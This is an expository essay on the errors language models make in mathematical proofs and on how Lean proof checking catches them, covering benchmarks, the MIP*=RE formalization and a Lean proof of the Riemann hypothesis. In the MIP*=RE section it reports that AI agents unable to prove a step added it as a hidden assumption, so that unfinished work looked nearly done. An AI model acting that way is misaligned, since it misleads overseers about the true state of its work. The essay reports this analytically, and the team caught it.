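In 41 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures, the largest group, the model set out to prove the wrong thing. In one example, a model declared a true statement false and tried to construct a counterexample. Another 26 failures (28%) came from unjustified assumptions, unjustified leaps, misapplied theorems or missing cases, and only one was a computational slip.

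The totals are about what one attempt at each of the 245 problems would produce. If that is how they were collected, GPT-5.5 went wrong in planning nearly as often as the weaker model (41 times against 48) but made far fewer reasoning errors after that stage (26 against 81, including 1 computational slip against 11). Most of the difference between the two models is therefore in execution.

The grader was strict, and by the estimate above, about 37 of the 94 proofs it rejected could have been valid. An overly strict grader is more likely to object to missing justification than to report a nonexistent calculation error, so the figures for leaps and assumptions may be too high, but this bias cannot explain why there are so few slips.

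Lenient grading could miss some slips, however. When GPT-5.5 judged other models' proofs, it passed 112 flawed ones, 15 of which had computational errors. Some of the eight false intermediate facts may also have begun as slips, because that category includes wrong formulas and inequalities. But even if all eight did, slips would explain only nine of the 94 failures.

The prompt told the models to show every computation, explain why each transformation is allowed, and state clearly if they were unsure of a step, so brevity alone does not explain their unjustified leaps.

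### A limit taken at a jump

In one easily missed error that Kong and colleagues describe, a proof takes limits at two points, z − δ and z + δ, without ensuring that a certain function is continuous there. The same step occurs in the proof of a standard theorem in probability.

The *distribution function* of a random quantity X is F(x) = P(X ≤ x), the probability that X is at most x. F jumps at any value that X takes with positive probability. A sequence X_n with distribution functions F_n converges to X *in distribution* if F_n(x) tends to F(x) at every x where F is continuous. F_n(x) need not tend to F(x) where F jumps.

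The theorem is that adding a vanishing error does not affect the limit. Suppose that X_n converges to X in distribution and that, for every δ > 0, the probability that |Y_n| > δ tends to 0. Then X_n + Y_n also converges to X in distribution.

To prove it, take a point z where F is continuous. If X_n ≤ z − δ and |Y_n| ≤ δ, then X_n + Y_n ≤ z. This gives a lower bound, and a similar argument gives an upper bound:

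F_n(z − δ) − P(|Y_n| > δ) ≤ P(X_n + Y_n ≤ z) ≤ F_n(z + δ) + P(|Y_n| > δ).

The next step in the flawed proof is that, as n grows, F_n(z − δ) tends to F(z − δ) and F_n(z + δ) tends to F(z + δ), so the middle probability ends up between F(z − δ) and F(z + δ). Letting δ shrink to 0 then squeezes that probability to F(z), because F is continuous at z.

Both inequalities and the conclusion are correct. But the proof uses convergence at z − δ and z + δ, and F is known to be continuous only at z.

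This can fail. For example, let X be −1 with probability 1/2, −1/2 with probability 1/4, −1/3 with probability 1/8, and so on, and let X_n = X + 1/n. Then F is continuous at z = 0. By the proof's reasoning with δ = 1/2, F_n(−1/2) should tend to F(−1/2) = 3/4. But adding 1/n moves the value −1/2 to the right of −1/2, so F_n(−1/2) = 1/2 for every n ≥ 2. A smaller δ does not necessarily help, because the natural choices, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, also put −δ at a jump of F.

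The gap in the original proof is recoverable, and one sentence is enough to repair it. F rises by 1 in total, so for each positive integer m, at most m of its jumps can have size 1/m or more, and all the jumps can therefore be listed. The positive numbers δ below any given bound cannot all be listed, so the writer can always choose a δ as small as needed for which F has no jump at z − δ or z + δ.

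To find this gap, a reader has to keep track of the exact condition in the definition, just as they would keep track of a number, and check that it holds at the points where the proof uses it. Recalculating would not reveal the gap, because every constant is right. Neither would testing the proof on the bell curve, which has no jumps.

An omission of this kind can also invalidate a proof. Kong and colleagues print a model's proof that the circle is the shortest closed curve enclosing a given area. The proof contains a harmless sign error. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because every other one is smaller than its own square and so can't be the largest.

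### Claims presented as standard

The same weakness turned up in research problems. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in the first round of First Proof and released its attempts. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five of the attempts as having a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also thought at first that its attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

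The model had some help from OpenAI's staff, who sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked for clearer versions of some arguments after hearing from experts, and chose the best of several attempts on some problems. They also used ChatGPT to help with verification, but still didn't catch the faulty proof.

In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) reviewed mathematicians' written comments on models' failed attempts at problems the mathematicians had set. Some models invented references. In other cases, models solved an easier problem without saying so, or carried out steps that were each correct without showing that they fitted together. On a geometry problem, for example, a model smoothed a surface near each corner but never checked that the smoothed pieces agreed where they overlapped.

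The clearest case of an unsupported claim came from Martin Hairer's problem, which was to determine whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, meaning that the two give probability zero to the same events. They are not equivalent. The model's proof relied on the claim that the original measure is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one. The proof described this as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" but gave no reference, and the claim is false in three dimensions, the setting of the problem. The later steps followed correctly from the claim, but the final answer was wrong.

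Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the problems, and none succeeded. They did not confirm any invented references, but each of the eight proofs depended on at least one substantial unjustified claim.

They also tried to detect unsupported claims automatically by searching for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asking another model to judge the results. This found such claims in only four of the eight proofs. In the others, the model that wrote the proof applied a real theorem outside its conditions or carried over a formula from an easier setting, without using a phrase that the search could detect.

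Eight proofs by a fairly weak model are little evidence of how often stronger models do this, but they show that a proof can cite only real papers and still rest on a false premise.

### Errors that a computer located

Whether a step is justified is partly a matter of taste, so some researchers have used computer checks to find errors. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write proofs, mostly for competition-style problems. The models paired each sentence with a step in Lean and did not see whether Lean accepted it. The researchers treated the first step that failed in Lean as the first error, and another model then judged whether the mathematics or only the Lean code was wrong.

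Unjustified assumptions were the most common error, accounting for 21.3% of the flawed proofs, followed by invalid bounds in inequalities, at 11.3%. Faults that seemed to lie only in the Lean code made up about a third, and the researchers removed them. Other errors included missing cases, wrong constructions and false algebraic identities. In one proof, the model stated an identity with a wrong coefficient and added, "as can be checked by expanding both sides".

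Many of the flagged steps may have been correct. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 examine 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest mathematical classes, and it judged 13 in each class to be sound. If those judgments were right, the two classes' shares would fall to about 12% and 6%, and unjustified assumptions would still outnumber bad bounds. The audit did not cover the other mathematical classes, so their shares could be more or less reliable.

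One of the printed proofs illustrates the problem. It starts from 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, and has to find four of them whose product is a fourth power. There are nine primes below 26, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents, and two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. The proof keeps removing such pairs until at most 512 numbers are left, which gives at least 737 pairs. The proof's sentence stating this is true and gives an adequate reason, but it is labeled as the first error, an unjustified assumption.

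The actual gap is in the next sentence, which takes the square root of each pair's product and assumes that there are as many different roots as pairs. Two pairs can share a root, since 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both equal 4². The Lean version counted roots instead of pairs one step earlier, which is probably why the label is on the wrong sentence. The missing case is easy to handle, because if two pairs both multiply to s², their four numbers multiply to s⁴, which is already a fourth power.

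### Models that reject their own steps

To avoid disputes over what counts as justified, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) removed the mathematics from the problems in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. Most of their 15 tasks use a very small formal language for basic logic, in which letters stand for statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The problems require no subject knowledge. A program checks each proof for the first real error, ignoring trivial deviations in notation.

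One study tested 24 models released since late 2024. On one of the easier proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-4.1. On a harder one, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 6% for the smaller o4-mini.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often made an invalid inference in a proof but rejected the same inference when asked about it separately. For example, a model might conclude "not B" from "A or B" and "A" in the middle of a proof, yet correctly answer on its own that this doesn't follow, because A and B can both be true. Even the best models were inconsistent in this way, including some that scored well on the task.

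The models therefore often break rules they have learned. This resembles Feng and colleagues' observation that a model can find flaws in its own solution when it is no longer given the reasoning behind it. It also fits Zhao's result that models do worse on a step when more work surrounds it. Isolating a step is harder in ordinary mathematics, though, because whether a step such as "F_n(z − δ) tends to F(z − δ)" is valid depends on what the proof has established about F, perhaps many pages earlier.

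Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that some leading models planned proofs surprisingly well but carried them out unreliably. Kong and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-5.5. Much of the difference is probably due to the tasks, because a proof in a formal language must include every small inference, whereas a written proof can skip many of them. The tests also covered different models, some considerably older than GPT-5.5.

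### Research proofs since June 2026

*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes how First Proof changed from an informal, ungraded experiment to a formal benchmark with stricter rules. In June, mathematicians refereed proofs by four AI systems on ten new problems. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

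The failures involved both planning and execution. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the team behind the best system, examined the four problems that, by his team's count, no system had solved. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on Nature's coverage, gives his preliminary findings. On some problems, the AI never found a key idea from the human solution. On others, it was heading in the right direction but did not complete all the details.

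Referees found only a few errors per proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected the second-round proofs on which the referees agreed, leaving out those from one system that made many errors. Of these 16 proofs, 13 were flawed, with 24 distinct errors among them, or just under two per flawed proof. The true number could be higher, because referees may stop looking once they find a fatal error.

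The strongest systems did better by the third round, in October. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems by itself, at a total cost of $36. ProofCouncil, which combines Astra with other models, solved nine for $1,888. In the second round, an earlier OpenAI model had solved five and ProofCouncil had solved seven. The systems had 24 hours and no human help.

A problem counted as "solved" if referees scored its proof 0.5 or higher on a scale from −1 to 1, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this allows minor errors that are easy to correct. It also advises against pooling the rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. With only ten problems, solving seven is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35%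 to 93%.

The scoring rewarded systems that withheld doubtful answers, because a wrong proof could lose points and a blank answer could not. Siege, an Anthropic system based on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five proofs, three of them correct. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 took part only as one of the models inside ProofCouncil, so it has no separate result.

References to earlier work were still a problem. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, so at least three of its correct proofs had inadequate citations. A missing citation does not necessarily make a proof wrong, but it can be unfair to earlier authors, and it makes the proof harder to check because the reader has to find the result and its exact conditions.

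In October, OpenAI released a much larger set of results, 372 from about 4,000 problems that it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others within four days. These 17 are 4.6% of the total, but that is not an error rate, because mathematicians could not have read most of the proofs closely in four days. Most of the 17 faulty proofs could be repaired, as many errors in human papers can be.

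### Which errors now dominate

Slips in routine steps do not seem to be the main reason strong models' proofs fail. They account for between one and nine of GPT-5.5's 94 failures, though that is one model on one benchmark. Such slips still happened in 2026, at least in weaker models. Bailey's tests found sign errors, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues quote a false identity.

It is less certain that errors about hypotheses and cited results have taken their place. Apart from planning failures, unsupported or misapplied claims are the largest group in Kong and colleagues' data, with 26 failures, and the largest class in LeanPRM. The reports from First Proof's first round describe the same kind of error. But a strict grader may have inflated Kong and colleagues' count, nearly half of the audited LeanPRM labels may be wrong, and the First Proof reports cover only a handful of cases. There is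 even less evidence for the newest models, because First Proof scores correctness, exposition and attribution but does not count errors by type.

This pattern partly supports both views described at the start. GPT-5.5 made few computational slips, which fits Bubeck's claim that AI has an advantage in keeping many things in mind. Litt's complaint that models overstate known results also has some support, since models presented false results as "standard" in Bailey's tests and in the first round of First Proof.

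Most of these tests used short proofs, so slips could still matter in very long ones. If the proofs in Kong and colleagues' benchmark averaged 20 steps, one computational slip in 245 proofs would be one in 4,900 steps. At that rate, a 1,000-step proof would have an 18% chance of containing at least one slip. If the eight false intermediate facts were also slips, the chance would be 84%.

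## Writing proofs that a computer checks line by line

Even at a rate as low as one slip in 4,900 steps, most proofs of 5,000 steps would contain at least one slip. A proof assistant such as Lean keeps them out of the finished proof by rejecting any step that does not follow from earlier ones. The Lean project began in 2013, according to its creator, de Moura (2025).

### How Lean works

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. Authors usually write the proof as a series of commands called *tactics*. A tactic can be a complicated program that searches for part of the argument, but nobody has to trust it, because it must produce a full list of elementary steps. The *kernel*, a small program at the center of Lean, then checks each step against fixed logical rules. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that if the kernel accepts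 a proof, the statement follows from the axioms no matter how the author found the proof. A proof by an AI model therefore requires no more trust in its author than a proof by a leading mathematician.

Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a community library of formal mathematics. To use one of its theorems, the author has to give the theorem's exact name and prove that all its conditions hold. This prevents the author from citing a "standard result" that nobody has proved, or applying a real theorem where its conditions don't hold. Both were among the most common faults in models' written proofs.

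An author who cannot yet prove a statement can write `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean then accepts the file with a warning and tracks which theorems depend on the missing proof.

### The theorem on uniform limits in Lean

The theorem that a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous takes nine lines to prove in Lean. Here g is the limit, and `f n y` is the value of the n-th function at y.

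```lean
import Mathlib

theorem limit_example (f : ℕ → ℝ → ℝ) (g : ℝ → ℝ) (x : ℝ)
    (cont : ∀ n : ℕ, ∀ ε : ℝ, ε > 0 → ∃ δ : ℝ, δ > 0 ∧
      ∀ y : ℝ, |y - x| < δ → |f n y - f n x| < ε)
    (unif : ∀ ε : ℝ, ε > 0 → ∃ N : ℕ, ∀ y : ℝ, |f N y - g y| < ε) :
    ∀ ε : ℝ, ε > 0 → ∃ δ : ℝ, δ > 0 ∧
      ∀ y : ℝ, |y - x| < δ → |g y - g x| < ε := by
  intro ε hε                                            -- 1
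  obtain ⟨N, hN⟩ := unif (ε / 3) (by linarith)          -- 2
  obtain ⟨δ, hδ, near⟩ := cont N (ε / 3) (by linarith)  -- 3
  refine ⟨δ, hδ, ?_⟩                                    -- 4
  intro y hy                                            -- 5
  obtain ⟨a1, a2⟩ := abs_lt.mp (hN y)                   -- 6
  obtain ⟨b1, b2⟩ := abs_lt.mp (near y hy)              -- 7
  obtain ⟨c1, c2⟩ := abs_lt.mp (hN x)                   -- 8
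  exact abs_lt.mpr ⟨by linarith, by linarith⟩           -- 9
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. The hypothesis `cont` is that each function in the sequence is continuous at x. The hypothesis `unif` is that for every ε, some f_N is within ε of g at all points at once. Uniform convergence also gives this bound for every later function, but the proof needs only one. The conclusion, after the colon that follows `unif`, is that g is continuous at x.

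| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Takes any ε and records, as `hε`, that it is positive |
| 2 | Uses `unif` with ε/3 to get N, and records as `hN` that f_N is within ε/3 of g everywhere |
| 3 | Uses the continuity of f_N with ε/3 to get δ |
| 4 | Offers this δ as the one the theorem asks for, leaving the final inequality to prove |
| 5 | Takes any y that is closer to x than δ |
| 6–8 | Rewrite the three distances as ordinary inequalities, such as −ε/3 < f_N(y) − g(y) < ε/3 |
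| 9 | Adds these inequalities up |

The tactic `linarith` does the adding. It searches for a combination of the known inequalities that gives the one still needed.

Lean enforces the order of the choices. Line 3 mentions N, so if it came before line 2, Lean would report N as an unknown name. Lean would also reject Cauchy's error. If the convergence were only pointwise, line 2 would need a specific point to produce N, and `hN` would hold only at that point. But the proof needs `hN` at both x and y, and y does not appear until line 5, after the choice of δ.

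Suppose the author writes ε/2 instead of ε/3 in line 3. The bounds on the three parts then add up to 7ε/6, which is more than ε. Lean accepts lines 1 to 8, because they are all still correct, and stops at line 9 with the message "linarith failed to find a contradiction". (The linarith tactic assumes that the desired inequality is false and tries to derive a contradiction.) Below the message, Lean lists all the facts available at that point, including f_N(y) − f_N(x) < ε/2.

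The message means only that the search failed, so the inequality could still be true. It also appears six lines after the choice that caused the error, and in a long proof the gap could be thousands of lines. If line 3 uses ε/4 instead, the total is 11ε/12 and Lean accepts the proof.

### The write-check-repair loop

A model can use these messages much as a programmer does. It writes a proof, Lean reports the first lines that fail, and the model edits them and tries again. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a session ends only when the target theorem passes with no `sorry` and no unapproved axiom, or when the budget runs out and the task goes to a person.

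With a checker, the model repeats each step until Lean accepts it, so a wrong step takes extra time but doesn't end up in the finished proof. If each attempt at a step has a probability q of being valid, a step takes 1/q attempts on average, and a chain of n steps takes about n/q. At q = 99%, a chain of 1,000 steps would almost never be right without a checker, but with one it takes only about 1,010 attempts. At q = 10%, it takes about 10,000.

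In terms of the repair formula, Lean catches every invalid step, and a careless repair cannot do hidden damage because Lean rechecks whatever depends on it. If someone enlarges K in the sampling proof, Lean will reject each later line that no longer holds. The loop also works where voting does not, because the model needs only one valid attempt at a step. If it gets the step right 40% of the time, that takes 2.5 tries on average.

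These calculations assume that a valid attempt is possible. If an intermediate claim is false, q is zero and the loop never ends. Lu and colleagues ran into this repeatedly. The search for a proof sometimes stalled because the step was hard, and sometimes because an agent had formalized the claim wrongly or the published paper had misstated it.

### Formal analysis without the loop

Models do much worse when they have to write a whole formal proof in one go. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 undergraduate theorems in mathematical analysis and 100 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, all stated in Lean. One undergraduate problem is to prove that, for any integrable function f and any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that the integral of |f| over any set of measure less than δ is below ε. Each attempt was a complete proof of up to 32,000 tokens, and the models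 apparently could not read Lean's messages and try again.

GPT-5.5 solved 16% of the undergraduate problems and 5% of the doctoral ones at least once in eight attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 13% and 5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 6% and 3%. The best model built specifically for formal proofs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved about 7% and under 1%.

GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.5% of single attempts at the undergraduate problems, and with eight attempts it solved only 16% of the problems. If every problem were equally hard and the attempts were independent, eight attempts would have solved about 42%. Most of the successes evidently came from a few problems that suited the model.

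Pu and colleagues sorted a sample of the failures into four types:

- *Invented or misnamed library results.* The model cites a theorem that Mathlib does not contain, often under a name that follows Mathlib's naming habits, or gives a real name without the prefix it needs.
- *Unfinished proofs.* The model leaves a `sorry`, or hands a simple tactic a problem beyond its power, for example by asking `linarith` for a complicated nonlinear inequality.
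- *Type errors.* The model mixes up kinds of object. In analysis it most often confuses ordinary real numbers with the extended ones, which include infinity and which Mathlib uses for measures.
- *Syntax errors.* The text is not valid Lean.

The most common failures were invented names and unfinished proofs. On the doctoral problems, Gemini mostly left proofs unfinished. Inventing a theorem name is like citing a false "well-known result" in an informal proof, except that Lean rejects it immediately.

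The Lean scores understate the models' mathematical ability. Pu and colleagues also asked three open models for written proofs of the same theorems and had GPT-5.5 grade them. GPT-5.5 judged 90 of GLM-5.1's undergraduate proofs and 75 of its doctoral proofs fully correct, yet in Lean GLM-5.1 solved one undergraduate problem and no doctoral ones, with 32 attempts at each. The counts of 90 and 75 are probably too high, because GPT-5.5 passed many flawed proofs in Kong and colleagues' tests, but the gap would still be very large if half of those written proofs were wrong. GLM-5.1 failed in Lean mostly because it lacked fluency in the language and familiarity with its library.

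Newer models have replaced all of these. But GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, also did most of the work on one of the longest formal proofs of research mathematics completed in the first half of 2026, where they could use the proof checker's feedback to revise their attempts.

### A proof made of error bounds

MIP* = RE is a theorem from 2020 about a referee who questions two provers that share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate. It says the referee can use their answers to verify membership in any set whose members a computer could list given unlimited time. Lu and colleagues formalized a central part of the proof, the analysis of the low individual-degree test.

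In this test, the referee asks for values at random points and along random lines, and checks whether the answers fit a single polynomial in m variables whose degree in each variable is at most d. The values come from a finite number system with q elements. The theorem is that if the provers pass with probability at least 1 − ε, their answers come approximately from such polynomials, with an error of at most

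ν = 100000·k²m⁴·(ε^(1/40000) + (d/q)^(1/40000) + exp(−k/(2560000m²))),

where k is a parameter that the prover of the theorem can choose.

The exponent is only 1/40000 because the bounds weaken over the course of the argument. The final bound is nontrivial only if ε is below 10^(−200,000). The proof goes by induction on the number of variables, and the error bounds at each stage come from those at the stage before, often after taking a square root. It is about a hundred pages long, and much of it consists of bounding errors.

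The subject also has a history of mistakes. A gap in the analysis of an earlier version of the test affected several later papers, including the original proof of MIP* = RE. The researchers who wrote that proof introduced the present test to fix the gap.

#### Who did what

Language models wrote every line of the Lean code. People, including one author of the published proof, set the goals, decided what to do when the formal proof and the published paper disagreed, and checked that the final definitions and theorem matched the paper. Other AI agents reviewed each proposed change against the paper. A shared outline, the *blueprint*, linked every claim in the paper to its Lean version and recorded which claims depended on which. This let models in new sessions pick up the state of the proof without any memory of earlier sessions.

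The main proof took 63 days. By 24 June 2026 the library had 126,367 lines in 337 files, with no `sorry` left. The recorded work, which includes some related preparation, used 30.1 billion tokens, or about 238,000 for each line of the finished library. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 account for about 80% of the tokens. Only 86 million tokens were output, so there were roughly 350 input tokens for each output token. Most of the input was code, outlines and error messages that the loop fed back to the models.

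That is far more effort than MA-ProofBench allowed, and people guided the work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loop. But it does show that a model which usually fails to write a textbook proof in one attempt can help build a correct proof of more than 100,000 lines.

#### Making the pieces fit

Fitting the lemmas together was harder than proving them one at a time. On 29 April, 114 of the 283 planned statements were still unfinished, although the work looked almost complete because only the main theorem still contained an explicit `sorry`. Agents that could not prove a step had sometimes added it to their lemma as an extra assumption. Lean correctly accepted these lemmas, but whoever used one next had to deal with the missing step.

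A mathematician who writes "assuming the previous bound" and never returns to it makes the same mistake. In Lean the mistake eventually shows, because the main theorem must be proved without that assumption. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of explicit `sorry` placeholders rose from one to ten. The last one disappeared on 23 May. The team also added automatic scans for such assumptions, which eventually blocked any change that contained one.

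#### Errors that the reviewers found

Lean guarantees that a proven bound holds, but the bound can still be needlessly large. The published proof quantifies the disagreement between two sets of measurements in two ways. For these measurements, one value is exactly twice the other, so if the larger is at most δ, the smaller is at most δ/2. An AI draft stated only that the smaller is at most the larger, which gives a bound of δ. Lean accepted the proof, but the weaker statement doubled the error bound each time another lemma used it. Ten such uses in a chain would make the final bound 1,024 times too large.

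A reviewer caught the loss, and the repaired version states the exact relation. Without the review, the error would probably have shown up much later, when no agent could prove an inequality because the bound it depended on had grown too large.

Another draft made the opposite mistake and stated a constant that was too small. The paper goes from one quantity to another in six steps, with errors 2δ, 2ε, md/q, md/q, 2ε and 2δ. These errors are squares of distances, and the square of a sum of six numbers can be up to six times the sum of their squares. The total error is therefore at most 6(4ε + 4δ + 2md/q), but the draft left out the 6, so its bound was six times stronger than the argument supports. An agent could have spent days trying to prove that bound from those six steps, and Lean would have rejected every attempt.

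In a formal proof, a bookkeeping error that makes a bound too small stops the work immediately, but one that makes a bound too large passes the checker and causes trouble only if a later step needs the lost factor.

By late July the project had collected 21,651 review comments and reports, mostly from AI reviewers. About 55% concerned the mathematics or its agreement with the paper, although other ways of sorting them gave shares between 45% and 52%. A model that read the whole record found 3,953 entries reporting a definite or plausible defect. One defect often produced several entries, so this is not a count of errors, but it shows that the models made a great many mistakes on the way to a proof with no invalid step.

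#### Errors in the published proof

The work also tested the human authors' bookkeeping. Agents filed 25 notes on places where the formal version and the paper disagreed. Some turned out to be faults in the formalization, and others were errors in the paper:

- At one point the authors completed a family of measurements without counting the extra error, which is 2ζ for a quantity ζ between 0 and 1. Since ζ is at most ζ^(1/8), changing a coefficient of 40 to 42 in front of ζ^(1/8) covers it.
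- One bound had a factor of km where the argument gives k²m.
- A typing error turned the condition k ≥ 400md into k ≥ md, which is too weak for a later step.
- The conditions allowed k = 0 when d = 0, a case in which the proof does not work.

All of these could be fixed. The final error bound was loose enough that it still holds with the corrected terms, and the theorem is true once two conditions on k are tightened.

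Later the system found a better bound, raising the exponent from 1/40000 to 1/8192. Near the end, the paper applies a general inequality twice and loses a square root each time. A stronger inequality holds for the measurements in question and avoids both losses.

That improvement came from a second project, in which newer models, led by GPT-6 Astra, formalized another component of MIP* = RE. They wrote 118,732 lines in 298.5 hours, a little over 12 days, and used less than half as many tokens as the first project. The existing library and procedures helped, so better models explain only part of the speedup. Thomas Vidick, one of the mathematicians who proved MIP* = RE, has since built on the first library to complete a formal proof of the whole theorem.

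### Fermat's Last Theorem

Writing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is almost entirely a matter of carrying out a plan that mathematicians have known since the 1990s. Anthropic reports that the version checked in August 2026 has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines, most of them machine-written. According to SiliconANGLE, the first attempt failed, and Claude succeeded after it got a tool that helps agents work out the best next step. As with MIP* = RE, how the work was organized seems to have mattered as much as the ability to prove a single lemma.

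### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released an even longer proof, of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalization to a related family of functions. The hypothesis says that the zeros of the zeta function, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all have real part 1/2. Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together and published it only as Lean code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Maier puts the number of theorems and lemmas at around 819,000.

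*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then took over most of the mathematics, including a decisive and very unusual construction that uses a chain of about √X operations, called theta lifts, for a sum over primes up to X. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. According to Maier, Alpöge openly says that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, so he cannot have kept track of its details himself.

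The order of choices matters in this proof too. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how the argument excludes a zero with real part greater than 1/2. For every small ε, one part of the proof gives an upper bound of x^(1/2+9ε) for certain sums over primes. A number θ is chosen after the supposed zero is given, and ε is chosen after θ. If the zero had real part 0.6, θ could be 0.55 and ε could be 0.005, which makes the exponent 0.545. If ε were fixed at 0.02 from the start, the exponent would be 0.68, which is too large to exclude the zero.

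#### The checks

Mathematicians began checking the code on the day of its release. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Rubinstein ran a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo.

| Check | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all the files | Broken or missing parts | No errors |
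| List the axioms used | A hidden assumption | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Run every file through the kernel again | Code that bypassed the kernel the first time | All 175,187 accepted |
| Run independently written kernels | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Accepted |
| Compare the statements with a separate file based on Mathlib | A quietly altered theorem | All five theorems match |

One of the independent kernels, nanoda, took 28 minutes to check the proof on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Older versions of two checkers could not process one construction in the code and stopped without finishing the check, but no checker rejected the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code by 21 November, when the Lean and Mathlib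 communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a written proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on the same hypothesis without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that within about eight hours, several readers had found problems in it with the help of AI models. Masullo's draft was unfinished, and Vakil had released it a year earlier than planned, so it is not a fair sample of careful human work. But it does show how much sooner a formal proof can be settled. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months before Vakil posted it, while two independent kernels accepted the 17 million lines on the day Alpöge released them.

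#### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and a more readable one has about 300,000. Rubinstein's team checked the compact edition the next day, and all six kernels they ran accepted it. Its theorem statements are identical to the originals.

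Deleting unused code would have shortened the proof very little. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese press report, describes a volunteer project that tried this. It could remove only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument takes up 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds tools for that argument, and much of it is established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Nearly every line had some use in the original, but the theorem did not need a proof nearly that long.

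Alpöge first said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later called that figure a joke, put the true length at about 60,000 pages, and said he would bet that most of the material is unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Rewriting a written proof on this scale would be reckless, because referees would have to start again from the beginning. With Lean, Rubinstein's team only had to rerun the checks on the new version, and the longest check took five hours.

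#### What the length says about reliability

By Rubinstein's count, the final theorems depend on 1,484,729 separate definitions and results, some of which belong to Mathlib. A written proof with that many steps would need an error rate below one in 2.1 million steps to have a better than 50% chance of containing no error. GPT-5.5's results on Kong and colleagues' benchmark suggest a rate of one error in 4,900 steps, which would put about 300 errors in the proof. No measurement of any person or model comes close to the accuracy required. Most of the 1.5 million definitions and results also contain many steps of their own.

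The absence of errors is therefore evidence about the kernel, and only weak evidence of how accurately Claude works. A model that got nine steps out of ten wrong could in principle have produced the same files, given enough time. The length is not a sign of difficulty or care either, since a version about 200 times shorter followed within a week.

The length does show that AI agents can keep hundreds of thousands of lemmas compatible, so that each one supplies exactly what the next one uses. No group of people has done this on such a scale, and the MIP* = RE project shows how easily lemmas can fail to fit together. Calculating the accuracy per step would require knowing how many attempts Lean rejected, but the released files contain only the attempts it accepted.

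## What a passed computer check does not settle

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. But the formal statement may not be the theorem its authors announced, and the written proof they published with it may still be wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to judge claims that Lean has checked a proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from November. He recommends asking four questions, especially if AI wrote the code:

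1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

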